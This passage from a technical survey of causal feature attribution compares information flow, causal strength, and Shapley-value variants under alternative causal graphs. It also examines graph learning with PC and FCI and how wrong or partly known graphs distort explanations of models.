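The arrow Z → X in PARITY and SCORE is an assumption. The data would look the same if the arrow ran the other way, or if there were no arrow and an unmeasured variable affected both features. Some measures give the same result in all three cases, while others change completely.

### Graphs that the data cannot tell apart

A causal graph implies that certain variables are independent, sometimes only once others are known. In the chain Z → X → W, for example, Z and W are independent once X is known. The same is true of Z ← X ← W and Z ← X → W, so independence tests cannot tell these three graphs apart. They form a Markov equivalence class, which Hadj Ali, Le Biannic and Wuillemin define as the set of graphs with the same conditional independences in *Quantifying a Causal Effect from a CPDAG with Targeted Exogenous Causal Knowledge*.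 Z → X ← W belongs to a different class because Z and W are independent until X is known. In this graph X is called a collider, a variable with two arrows pointing into it.

Two features with an arrow between them are dependent whichever way the arrow points, so both directions belong to the same class. A hidden common cause is an unmeasured variable that acts on two or more measured ones. It can produce the same dependence without any arrow between the features. This leaves three candidate graphs for PARITY and SCORE:

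- A: Z → X
- B: X → Z
- C: U → X and U → Z, where U is hidden and there is no arrow between X and Z

In all three graphs, X and Z have arrows into the output, because those arrows describe the model. The joint distribution of X and Z is also the same in all three, with the features agreeing in 90% of cases in PARITY and having a correlation of 0.8 in SCORE. The graphs differ only in what happens when someone changes a feature in the world. Changing X affects Z only in graph B, and changing Z affects X only in graph A.

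### The measures under each graph

With Z imposed, the flow from X to the output of PARITY is 0.469 bits in graph A, because X still copies Z. In graphs B and C the flow is 1 bit, because X remains equally likely to take either value when Z is set.

X makes the whole intrinsic contribution of 0.469 bits in graph A, and Z makes it in graph B. In B, the copying error is Z's noise term N_Z, so Z = X XOR N_Z and the output equals N_Z. The measure is undefined in C because it requires independent noise terms, and U is part of the noise in both features.

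| PARITY (bits) | A: Z → X | B: X → Z | C: hidden cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total flow from X | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flow from X, Z imposed | 0.469 | 1 | 1 |
| Flow from Z, X imposed | 1 | 0.469 | 1 |
| Causal strength of X → output | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Intrinsic contribution of X | 0.469 | 0 | undefined |
| Intrinsic contribution of Z | 0 | 0.469 | undefined |

In SCORE, X and Z swap roles between graphs A and B, so their total flows of 0.5 and 1.66 bits swap too. In graph C, setting either feature leaves the other unchanged, so both have a total flow of 0.5 bits. For the causal strength, the table uses output noise of variance 0.01, because without noise the strength would be infinite.

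| SCORE | A: Z → X | B: X → Z | C: hidden cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total flow from X (bits) | 0.5 | 1.66 | 0.5 |
| Total flow from Z (bits) | 1.66 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Causal strength of X → output (bits) | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Intrinsic variance of X | 0.36 | 3.24 | undefined |
| Intrinsic variance of Z | 3.24 | 0.36 | undefined |

Causal strength stays the same across the graphs because, under Janzing and colleagues' locality postulate, it depends only on the model and the joint distribution of its inputs. The interventional Shapley value also stays the same because it depends only on those two things.

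Total flow includes a feature's influence through other features, so it depends on the direction of the arrows between features. The intrinsic contribution also depends on these arrows because it subtracts what a feature inherits from its causes. Flow with Z imposed is meant to measure direct influence, but it also changes with the graph, because the graph determines how much X can vary once Z is set.

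A measure can also stay the same across graphs when the effect of setting a feature changes. In PARITY, the total flow from X is zero under all three graphs. Under A and C, setting X disrupts the output, making it 0 or 1 with equal probability. Under B, setting X is harmless because Z follows X and the output is still 1 in only 10% of cases.

Adding U to graph C makes the intrinsic contribution well defined, but its value then depends on how X and Z are generated from U. In PARITY, if one of X and Z equals U and the other is a faulty copy of it, the faulty copy contributes 0.469 bits. If both copy U with the same error rate, each contributes 0.234 bits. In SCORE, if the mechanisms are linear, U accounts for between 3.20 and 3.24 of the total variance of 3.6, and neither feature contributes more than 0.36. A feature that accounts for 90% of the variance under graph A or B would therefore account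 for at most 10% under C.

### Whether a feature graph is needed at all

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing and colleagues argue that explaining a model's output does not require a causal graph of the features. They distinguish a real feature from the value entered into the algorithm. In their view, the entered values don't affect one another, so the explanation only requires knowing that the inputs cause the output.

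Heskes and colleagues reject this separation. They object that it leaves only direct effects, so a root cause that acts through other features, such as a genetic marker, gets no credit. They also appeal to norm theory, the idea from psychology that people explain an event by comparing it with a more normal alternative. What is normal depends on context, as with temperature in their bicycle rental example.

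Their main illustration is a linear model that does not use one of its two features. Suppose a lender's model returns X and does not use Z, the features are distributed as in SCORE, and an applicant has x = z = 1. The output is then 1 point above average. The table shows how many points each method assigns to Z. The last column is a fourth case that Heskes and colleagues consider, in which the two features influence each other until they reach equilibrium.

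| Method | A: Z → X | B: X → Z | C: hidden cause | Mutual influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional Shapley | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Observational Shapley | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Asymmetric Shapley | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Causal Shapley | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

The asymmetric version cannot distinguish the last two columns, because neither case gives the features an order. Heskes and colleagues give the example of a model that uses obesity and sleep apnoea to predict how long people sleep. If the two conditions worsen each other, treating obesity would also reduce apnoea. If a genetic predisposition causes both, treating obesity would not reduce apnoea, and obesity should get no credit for the effects of apnoea.

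Janzing and colleagues ask what would happen if someone changed an entry in the applicant's record, while Heskes and colleagues ask what would happen if the applicant changed. An auditor checking whether the model uses a forbidden input needs the first answer, and a graph of the features would only add a source of error. An applicant deciding whether to earn more or save more needs the second answer, which can be wrong even if the model is completely known, because it depends on facts about applicants.

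The psychological argument is weaker because Heskes and colleagues did not test their explanations on users and say that such studies are still needed. Janzing's work also suggests that the two positions are compatible, since he co-authored the paper that introduced the intrinsic causal contribution, which requires a complete graph.

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, make a similar point by asking what it means for a feature to be irrelevant. A feature can be irrelevant in at least five senses:

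- Functional: changing it never changes the model's output.
- Marginal: it has no mutual information with the outcome.
- Conditional: it has no mutual information with the outcome once the other features are known.
- Predictive: leaving it out does not increase the lowest achievable error.
- Causal: setting it to different values does not change the distribution of the outcome.

In PARITY, X is irrelevant in the marginal and causal senses and relevant in the other three. For example, the best strategy without X is to always predict 0, which is wrong in 10% of cases. Only the causal sense requires knowledge of how the features affect one another.

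Raskutti and colleagues leave the five senses unranked, but they warn against benchmarking methods against each other unless the methods target the same sense. By that standard, several of the comparisons in which one Shapley variant or ranking "beats" another are of little use for choosing between them.

Fairness criteria also differ in whether they need a causal graph. Demographic parity requires zero mutual information between a protected attribute and the model's output, so it can be checked without a graph. Counterfactual fairness needs a graph because it concerns the attribute's causal effect.

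### When the target is a real-world outcome

Causal strength loses its advantage if the target is the outcome itself, such as whether a borrower defaults. Nobody can list all the direct causes of a default or run its mechanism on chosen inputs. An analyst has to guess the direct causes, and any that are missing may also affect the recorded features.

To see how much this matters, suppose an outcome in the world follows the rule of PARITY or SCORE under graph A, but nobody recorded Z. Z is then a hidden common cause of X and the outcome. An analyst who assumes that X is the only cause, apart from independent noise, would get the following results:

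| Measure for X | PARITY, true | PARITY, Z missing | SCORE, true | SCORE, Z missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total flow (bits) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.66 |
| Causal strength (bits) | 1 | 0 | infinite | 1.66 |
| Intrinsic contribution | 0.469 bits | 0 bits | 0.36 (variance) | 3.24 (variance) |

The missing variable hides the influence of X in PARITY. In SCORE, it more than triples the total flow and multiplies the intrinsic contribution by nine. More data would not help, because the analyst has estimated the relation between X and the outcome correctly but misinterpreted it causally.

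It would be useful to know when a model's reliance on a feature does indicate a cause in the world. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, study this for binary features. They change one feature from 0 to 1 in the model's input, hold the others fixed, and average the change in the predicted probability over the data. They claim that this average is non-zero exactly for the direct causes of the outcome, provided that:

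- there are no hidden variables
- no feature is an effect of the outcome
- the model has learned the true conditional probabilities
- the data contain no independences except those that the graph implies, an assumption called faithfulness

The user then needs to know only that none of the features comes after the outcome, not how the features affect one another. With m features, the user needs m facts instead of about m²/2. For example, biologists often know that gene activity precedes the production of a protein without knowing how the genes affect each other.

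The claim seems to need a correction, because positive and negative changes can cancel in the average. Suppose Z is a fair coin and X equals Z in 90% of cases. When Z is 0, the probability of default is 0.2 for X = 0 and 0.4 for X = 1. When Z is 1, the probability is 0.8 for X = 0 and 0.6 for X = 1. Changing X from 0 to 1 therefore raises the probability by 0.2 when Z is 0 and lowers it by 0.2 when Z is 1. Since each value of Z is equally likely, the average change is zero, even though X is a direct cause and all four conditions hold. Averaging the absolute changes would avoid this problem, as would using causal strength.

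When some variables are hidden, the method can also flag features that are not causes. Suppose occupation affects savings, and an unrecorded illness affects both savings and default. Among people with the same savings, occupation then carries information about illness, because someone with a well-paid job and low savings is more likely to have been ill. The model therefore uses occupation even if occupation has no effect of its own on default.

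Cheng and colleagues propose removing such features by testing whether they are independent of the outcome. This works here if savings do not affect default. If they do, occupation is associated with default through savings, so the test does not remove occupation. Cheng and colleagues report that such cases were rare in their experiments. The test also depends heavily on faithfulness, and in PARITY it would discard both causes of the output.

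Cheng and colleagues consider a causal interpretation impossible if the outcome has a hidden direct cause with no recorded cause or effect among the features. That seems too strict, because a hidden cause unconnected to the features only adds noise to the outcome. It makes the predictions less accurate but does not create a false association.

### Features that are effects of the outcome

A feature that is an effect of the outcome, such as a symptom, has no causal influence on the outcome, however much the model relies on the feature. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) shows that when a model relies on such a feature, other features can get misleading credit too.

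In their example, a doctor measures a patient's blood glucose G to find out whether the patient has diabetes (Y = 1), but the patient has eaten breakfast. C is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast, and

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise

In this data set, 15% of patients have diabetes, the noise has a standard deviation of 10, and C has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25. The graph is C → G ← Y, so neither feature affects the disease, but a good model uses both to predict it. For a glucose reading of 130, the probability of diabetes is 97% if C is 30, 21% if C is 60, and 0.2% if C is 90. Diabetes is less likely after a large breakfast because the breakfast explains the high reading.

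Observational Shapley values therefore assign negative credit to a large breakfast, as if it protected against diabetes. Breakfast and diabetes become dependent only because the calculation conditions on glucose, a collider, which is an error called collider bias.

Martin and Haufe's remedy treats the feature of interest differently from the others, which they call its context. They observe the feature but set the context by intervention. The contribution of Xⱼ in the context S is

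E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

and the cc-Shapley value averages this over contexts with the usual Shapley weights. Setting glucose cuts the arrows into it, so breakfast is no longer connected to diabetes and gets a value of zero. More generally, a feature that has no open path to the outcome in the graph always gets zero.

The following table divides the credit for a patient with a glucose reading of 130 and C = 30. The predicted probability is 97%, which is 82 percentage points above average.

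| Method | Glucose | Breakfast | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational Shapley | 42 | 40 | 82 |
| cc-Shapley | 42 | 0 | 42 |

The cc-Shapley values do not add up to the full distance, which Martin and Haufe accept as a consequence of treating the feature and its context differently. Breakfast still helps indirectly, since part of the credit for glucose comes from reading it when breakfast is known.

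The other causal measures do not solve this problem. Do-Shapley values and intrinsic contributions are zero for both features, which is correct for causal influence but does not show that glucose is informative. Causal Shapley values explain the model's output, so breakfast still gets negative credit. Asymmetric Shapley values work for this example if rewritten in terms of the outcome. But if diabetes affects X through M, they give X no credit, although they would give it credit if X affected diabetes through M.

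In a second simulated example, the features are glucose, average blood sugar and body mass index (BMI). A high BMI raises the risk of diabetes, but its observational Shapley values are mostly negative because a high BMI also partly explains high blood sugar readings. Intervening to set those readings changes neither BMI nor diabetes, so the cc-Shapley value of BMI equals its simple association with diabetes, which is positive.

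Martin and Haufe also tested the method on measurements of eight proteins, using a published causal graph and predicting the level of one protein, PKA, from the other seven. High levels of the protein P38 often got negative observational values, although P38 alone is positively associated with PKA. The cc-Shapley values agreed better with such simple associations. This suggests that the method removes some collider bias, but the evidence is weak because simple associations can also be misleading.

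The negative credit for breakfast correctly describes the model, which lowers its prediction after a large breakfast. A doctor checking the model would want to know this. Martin and Haufe call the credit false, but it is false only as a statement about diabetes.

The feature of interest is only observed in the cc-Shapley value, so the value does not measure causal influence either. Glucose gets a high value, but lowering a patient's glucose would not change whether the patient had diabetes when glucose was measured. A feature that only shares a cause with the outcome can also get credit. The method is best suited to finding which features are informative about an outcome without being misled by colliders. It requires a known graph without hidden common causes. It also requires two fitted models for every combination of feature and context, so in its present form it does not scale to many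 features.

### Computing interventions from observed data

Even with a correct graph, an analyst cannot always compute the effect of an intervention from observed data. If all the direct causes of X are measured and every relevant combination of values occurs in the data, the analyst can compute the effect with the back-door adjustment, adjusting for those causes. A hidden common cause does not always need to be measured. In graph C, U connects X to the model's output only through Z, so adjusting for Z is enough. If U also acted directly on a real-world outcome, adjusting for Z would remove only part of the confounding between X and that outcome.

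Partial dependence plots are a common way to display how a model uses a feature. Such a plot sets the feature to x in every row of the data and averages the model's predictions. Hadj Ali and colleagues point out that this is the same calculation as the back-door adjustment with all the other inputs as the adjustment set. If the model is accurate and those inputs form a valid adjustment set, the plot also shows the feature's effect on the real-world outcome.

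Suppose SCORE describes an outcome and a model has learned it perfectly. The plot for X shows a rise of 1 for each unit of X, which is the correct total effect in A and C. In B, the correct total effect is 1.8 because raising X also raises Z. The plot leaves out the effect through Z because it holds Z's distribution fixed.

A partly known graph can be enough. One can summarise a Markov equivalence class in a single graph that has an arrow wherever all members agree on the direction and a plain line wherever they differ. Hadj Ali and colleagues use a criterion by Maathuis and Colombo to decide whether such a summary determines the effect of X on an outcome:

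1. If the outcome is a direct cause of X, the effect is zero.
2. Otherwise, delete all arrows that leave X.
3. If no path of lines and forward arrows still leads from X to the outcome, adjust for the known direct causes of X.
4. If such a path remains, the criterion does not apply until someone supplies the direction of at least one more line.

In SCORE, with the line between X and Z undirected, deleting X → output leaves the path X — Z → output. The direction of the line must therefore come from outside the data. The analyst needs to adjust for Z if the direction is Z → X, but not if it is X → Z.

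In larger graphs, most of the missing directions may be irrelevant. Hadj Ali and colleagues prove that a line can matter only if a path of lines connects it to X, so an expert can ignore the rest. One answer can also settle several directions. Suppose V and W each have a line to X but none to each other. If the expert says that V → X, then X → W must hold, because W → X would make X a collider, which would have been detectable in the data. In Hadj Ali and colleagues' simulations, choosing questions this way considerably reduced the number an expert had to answer.

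### Reporting a range

When nobody can supply the missing directions, an analyst can compute the measure for every graph that fits the data and report the range. If only graphs A and B are possible, the total flow from Z in SCORE is either 0.5 or 1.66 bits, and Z's intrinsic contribution is either 10% or 90% of the variance. Each arrow into the output has the same causal strength in both graphs. Reporting the results graph by graph is better than giving a separate range for each feature, because separate ranges would hide the fact that X and Z cannot both have a total flow of 1.66 bits.

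Hidden common causes widen the range, and checking graph C alone does not show by how much, since an arrow and a hidden cause can be present together. Suppose that raising Z by 1 in the world changes X by a, and that a hidden common cause accounts for the rest of their correlation. If all relations are linear and Gaussian, the total flow from Z to the output of SCORE is

½ log₂[1 + (1 + a)² / (1 − 1.6a + a²)]

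This gives 0.5 bits for a = 0 (graph C) and 1.66 bits for a = 0.8 (graph A). Other values of a are also consistent with the observed correlation of 0.8. For a = −1, the effect of Z through X cancels its direct effect and the flow is zero. For a = 1, the flow reaches its maximum of 1.73 bits. The flow could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 1.73 bits. An experiment that changed Z for a random group of people and recorded X would determine a, and therefore the flow.

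## Learning the graph from data, and explaining with a wrong one

If nobody knows how the features act on one another, an analyst can try to learn the graph from data. The best-known method is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It starts with a line between every pair of variables and deletes a line if the two variables are independent, either outright or given some set of other variables. It then looks for colliders. If Z and W each have a line to X but none to each other, and X is not in the set that made them independent, both lines must point into X. Further rules direct any line that would create another collider or a cycle if it pointed the other way. The other lines stay undirected because the data fit either direction. PC therefore usually returns a Markov equivalence class rather than a single graph. For the two features of SCORE, it returns one undirected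 line.

With limited data, the independence tests make mistakes, and a single mistake can make PC return one wrong graph instead of a class of graphs that includes the true one. Suppose the true graph is Z → X → W, with linear Gaussian relations and a correlation of 0.3 along each arrow. Z and W then have a correlation of only 0.09. With 200 cases, a test at the usual 5% level misses a correlation this weak about three times in four. PC then deletes the line between Z and W without conditioning on X, concludes that X is a collider, and returns Z → X ← W, in which the arrow between X and W is reversed. The correct answer is a class of three graphs.

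Learning only the part of the graph near the variable of interest takes less computation than learning the whole graph. *Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations* (2022) notes that the computation needed to find a complete graph grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables, while for a local graph it grows only polynomially. But *Local Markov Equivalence for PC-style Local Causal Discovery* (2025) shows that local searches can add false edges, because some paths keep two variables dependent no matter what the search conditions on.

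### One explanation for each possible graph

Roos, Gerwinn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Local Explainability by Learning Causal Graphs from Data*, compute causal Shapley values across the learned class and give the user the whole list. For the applicant with x = z = 1 in SCORE, the list has two entries:

| Graph | Z | X |
|---|---|---|
| Z → X | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| X → Z | 0.6 | 1.4 |

The interventional and observational Shapley values both give each feature 1 point, which is also the average of the two entries. This equal split is wrong for both graphs on the list. It would be right if a hidden common cause explained the correlation, but the list leaves out that case because PC assumes there are no hidden common causes.

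The list can be very long. If every pair of ten features has an undirected line, the class contains 10! graphs, or about 3.6 million. Roos and colleagues propose two efficient methods for estimating the list. Both use the fact that some graphs in a class give the same result for an intervention. For example, in the class that contains Z → X → W, setting Z affects X in only one of the three graphs, so the other two can share a calculation. Across all eight groups of features, the three graphs need 16 calculations instead of 24.

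On synthetic and real data, the explanations matched the true causal effects better than Shapley values that ignore causal relations did. Even when the learned class was wrong, in most settings the explanations were closer on average to the true causal Shapley values than the interventional and observational values were.

This is encouraging, but an average over settings is weak evidence about a single case. In SCORE, if Z → X is correct, one entry on the list is exact and the other is off by 0.8 points per feature. The average error is 0.4, the same as for the equal split. The list is therefore no closer on average than the equal split when the data give no direction. Its advantage presumably comes from lines that the algorithm can delete or direct.

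### Causal SHAP: weighting by estimated effects

Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, want one number per feature instead of a list. They combine PC with IDA ("intervention calculus when the DAG is absent"), which estimates the effects along the arrows for each graph in the class. Their method works as follows:

1. Learn the graph with PC, and average IDA's estimate for each arrow over the graphs in the class.
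2. Multiply the estimates along each path from feature i to the real-world outcome, and add up the paths to get the feature's total effect Wᵢ.
3. Compute each feature's causal Shapley value from the learned graph, drawing the features that are not set from linear regressions on their parents.
4. Multiply each value by γᵢ = |Wᵢ| / Σ|Wⱼ|.
5. Rescale the results so that they sum to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

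Step 3 measures the effect of an intervention, which is how much the expected output changes when someone sets a feature. The values after steps 4 and 5 no longer measure this. Suppose the outcome follows SCORE, the model has learned it perfectly and the graph is correct. The total effects are 1.8 for Z and 1 for X. For the applicant with x = z = 1, steps 4 and 5 change the causal Shapley values from 1.4 to 1.62 for Z and from 0.6 to 0.38 for X. Z's influence through X counts twice, once in the Shapley value and once in the weight.

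The rescaling can reverse the signs. For example, an applicant with z = 0.5 and x = −0.8 has a score 0.3 below average. The causal Shapley values are 0.7 for Z and −1.0 for X. Weighting them by 1.8 and 1 gives 1.26 and −1.0, which sum to 0.26. Step 5 then multiplies both by a negative number to make the sum −0.3, giving −1.45 for Z and 1.15 for X. The applicant would learn that Z lowered the score and X raised it, when the opposite is true. Such an applicant is not especially rare, since x is only two standard deviations below the value that z predicts.

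The weights are also unsuitable for an audit because they measure effects on the real-world outcome rather than on the model's output. A feature with no causal path to the outcome gets zero even if the model uses nothing else. Ng and colleagues consider this an advantage. In their first synthetic data set, smoking and stress both raise lung cancer risk and coffee consumption, while coffee has no effect on the risk. Causal SHAP gave coffee zero, whereas Kernel SHAP, a standard way to estimate Shapley values, gave it 1.95. Kernel SHAP treats the features as independent, so its result suggests that the trained model responds to the coffee entry, a dependence that Causal SHAP hides.

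Ng and colleagues used the ordinary Shapley values of a model that received only the direct causes as the correct answer. They report a root mean squared error of 0.017 for Causal SHAP and 1.64 for the next best of five other methods. For five of the six methods, however, the reported figures are sums of squared errors that leave out coffee. The root mean squared error across smoking and stress would be 0.09 for Causal SHAP and 0.90 for the next best method, so Causal SHAP still comes first.

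The test was also easy in that the independences in both synthetic data sets determine the direction of every arrow, so neither data set shows what happens when the class contains several graphs. With several graphs, the averaging in step 1 can produce an effect that is wrong for all of them. For example, if the effect of Z on X is 0.8 in one graph and 0 in another, the average is 0.4.

Ng and colleagues used real data on irritable bowel syndrome and colorectal cancer. They added features in order of importance and measured the model's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Causal SHAP scored 0.8594 on the first data set and 0.6271 on the second, against 0.8589 and 0.6263 for the best alternatives. These differences are far smaller than the standard deviations of about 0.02. Features that predict the outcome also raise the AUROC, whether or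 not they cause it.

### Allowing for hidden common causes

The FCI algorithm extends PC to data with hidden common causes. In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) use it to explain image classifiers. They describe each image by features that people can recognise, such as the shape of a bird's wing, and learn a graph over these features and the classifier's prediction. Hidden common causes are likely here because the list of features may omit something the classifier uses. The only thing they specify in advance is that the prediction does not cause any feature of the image.

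FCI can draw three kinds of arrow between a feature and the prediction:

- An ordinary arrow means that the feature is a direct or indirect cause of the prediction.
- An arrow with a head at both ends means that the feature is not a cause, and that something hidden acts on both.
- An arrow with a circle at the feature's end means that the feature may be a cause, but the association may also come from a hidden common cause.

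In a simulation, Sani and colleagues generated images of horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and triangles. The classifier used only the bars, but triangles were more common in images with horizontal bars or circles. The researchers left horizontal bars out of the feature list to test how well FCI works when a relevant feature is missing.

FCI correctly drew a two-headed arrow between triangles and the prediction. Circles are related to triangles but independent of the prediction, which makes triangles a collider, so the arrow must have a head at the triangles' end. The other head comes from the prior knowledge. Without the circles, FCI could not have ruled out triangles as a cause.

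No feature plays the same role for vertical bars, so FCI could identify them only as a possible cause, although the classifier does use them. The graph also shows that a hidden feature affects both triangles and the prediction, but not that this feature is a horizontal bar.

Sani and colleagues then applied the method to two real classifiers, running FCI on many random resamples of each data set to see which arrows persisted. For a classifier that sorts birds into nine groups, with 3,538 images and 26 features, the most stable causes or possible causes of the output were wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape. For a pneumonia classifier, with 240 chest X-rays and seven findings, they were infiltration, atelectasis (a collapsed part of the lung) and effusion (fluid around the lung). The arrows from these three findings were ordinary in some resamples and had a circle in others, so hidden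 common causes remained possible.

These results are plausible, but no true graph exists to check them against. For the X-ray data, Sani and colleagues chose the 120 images without pneumonia from those whose reports mentioned no findings, so every finding in the data set occurs only in images with pneumonia. This selection can create associations between findings that have no common cause in patients.

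Like PC, FCI assumes faithfulness, so in PARITY it would miss both causes of the output. If the features are the model's own inputs, one can avoid this error by changing them and running the model. That is harder for a feature such as wing shape, because changing it means editing the image.

Sani and colleagues also show how omitting a feature can distort Shapley values. In their example, the prediction contains the product of two features, Z₁ and Z₃, with weight μ. When Z₁ has its average value, its correct Shapley value is −½μ times the covariance of Z₁ and Z₃. If the analyst leaves out Z₃, the Shapley value of Z₁ is zero, so Z₁ appears irrelevant.

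### Damaging a graph on purpose

One can test how much a wrong graph matters by starting with a correct graph and introducing errors. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did this in *Causal Integrated Gradients* for a method that divides a single prediction among thousands of features. Ordinary integrated gradients moves the input in small steps from a baseline to its actual value and credits each feature with the change in output its own movement produces. The causal version first learns to predict each feature from its parents. It then credits the parents for the part of the feature's movement that they predict, and the feature for the rest.

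In SCORE, with x = z = 1 and a baseline of zero, this gives Z 1.8 points and X 0.2, as Shapley Flow does. If the arrow Z → X is missing from the graph, each feature gets 1 point. If the arrow is reversed, Z gets 0.2 and X gets 1.8, an error twice as large as when the arrow is missing.

Michiels and colleagues ran their main test on simulated gene activity. They trained a neural network to predict how far each cell had developed. A good explanation should rank the regulatory genes that drive the simulation above the other genes. A score of 0 means the ranking is no better than random, and 100 means it is perfect. With the correct graph, the method scored 97.8. The table gives the average scores over five runs after they damaged a share of the arrows among the driving genes.

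| Damage | 25% of arrows | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrows removed | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| Arrows reversed | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |
| False arrows added | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |

Reversing a quarter of the arrows did more harm than removing half of them. Damage among background genes that play no part in development hardly mattered, with the score never falling below 96. Michiels and colleagues found the same general pattern on synthetic data with 100 to 1,000 features, where they compared the rankings with the true effects of interventions. Removing or reversing arrows did substantial harm, and adding them did very little.

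They suggest that added arrows are harmless because the data show no dependence along them, so the learned effect of each one shrinks towards zero. But their test never removed a true arrow while adding false ones. If a feature's real causes are missing from the graph, the method can attribute their influence to a false arrow. Suppose a hidden common cause explains the whole correlation in SCORE. The method would then learn an effect of 0.8 along a false arrow Z → X and move 0.8 points of credit from X to Z. A graph drawn from incomplete knowledge can easily contain such an arrow, so it would be unwise to add arrows freely based on this result.

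Michiels and colleagues also tested the effect of omitting a variable. They took features with two parents, removed one parent from the graph, and compared the indirect effects that the method calculated with those based on the true mechanisms. For linear mechanisms, the typical error was 79% of the size of the true indirect effect with one parent missing, and 29% with both present. For mechanisms in which the parents interact, the figures were 74% and 29%. Leaving out a cause therefore produced much more error than using a simple additive model for an interaction.

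Michiels and colleagues tested whether the method scores well on gene data only because it receives the graph and favours genes near the top of it. They looked at six transitions between cell states, each driven by different regulators. The graph was the same for all cells, yet the method ranked the right regulators highly for all six transitions. DeepSHAP, which uses no graph, did so for two.

### Testing how much the order matters

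An analyst without a correct graph cannot measure the damage this way, but can still vary the assumptions. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, extend the idea behind asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over orders that respect the graph. They also give each feature a weight, so that among the permitted orders, a feature with a larger weight tends to come later. The user can then vary one weight, keep the others fixed, and see how the credit changes. They call this priority sweeping.

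If the user specifies no arrow between X and Z in SCORE, varying Z's weight changes Z's credit from 1.8 points, when Z almost always comes first, to 0.2, when it almost always comes last. The user can see that the result depends heavily on the order.

If the user specifies an arrow, however, only one order remains and the weights have no effect. Someone who enters X → Z by mistake gets 0.2 points for Z at every weight. Lee and colleagues note that changing the weights never deletes or reverses an arrow, although an extreme weight can have the same effect as adding one. Priority sweeping can therefore show that a missing arrow matters, but not that an existing arrow is wrong. A result that stays the same at every weight may only mean that the graph allows a single order.

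### Leaving an arrow unknown

Instead of guessing an arrow's direction, one can leave it open. Reuter, Dhir and colleagues (2026) study this in *Use What You Know*, but for estimating causal effects rather than explaining a model. They work with causal foundation models, which are neural networks trained on many synthetic data sets with known causes to predict the effect of an intervention in a new data set.

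In their version, the user can state for any two variables that the first causes the second, that it does not, or that the relation is unknown. The cause may be indirect, which makes the question easier to answer. For example, people can agree that smoking causes cancer without knowing every step in between. The user can also rule out some causes from the order of events, since a later event cannot cause an earlier one. Reuter and colleagues report that even partial information substantially improved the estimates.

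Their simplest example shows why leaving an arrow's direction unspecified can be better than specifying the wrong one. T and Y are correlated because Y = 0.25T plus noise, but the direction can't be inferred from the data. Without further information, the network gives equal weight to T → Y and Y → T. Raising T by 1 increases Y by 0.25 in the first case and by 0 in the second, so the average prediction is 0.125. The error is half as large as with the wrong arrow, and the squared error is a quarter as large. Specifying a direction therefore lowers the expected squared error only if the user is more than 75% sure of it.

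The difference can be larger when measured in bits. The mixed prediction gives half its weight to the correct distribution, so the relative entropy from the correct distribution to the prediction is at most 1 bit. With the wrong arrow, the prediction for Y ignores T, so the average relative entropy equals the mutual information between T and Y, which has no upper limit.

### What the tests cover

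Most of these experiments concern Shapley values or similar ways of dividing a prediction among features. Sani and colleagues ask which features are causes, and Reuter and colleagues estimate the effects of interventions. None of the experiments used a learned or damaged graph to compute Ay and Polani's information flow, Janzing and colleagues' causal strength or the intrinsic causal contribution.

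A wrong feature graph does not affect the causal strength of arrows into a model's output, but it can distort total flow, even making it positive when the true value is zero. Suppose a model returns X, and the features follow the chain Z → X → W with correlations of 0.3. Changing W in the world does not affect the model's output, so the total flow from W is zero. In small samples, the PC algorithm often finds the false collider Z → X ← W instead, which gives a flow of 0.07 bits. Collecting more cases would not remove this error unless the analyst also relearned the graph.
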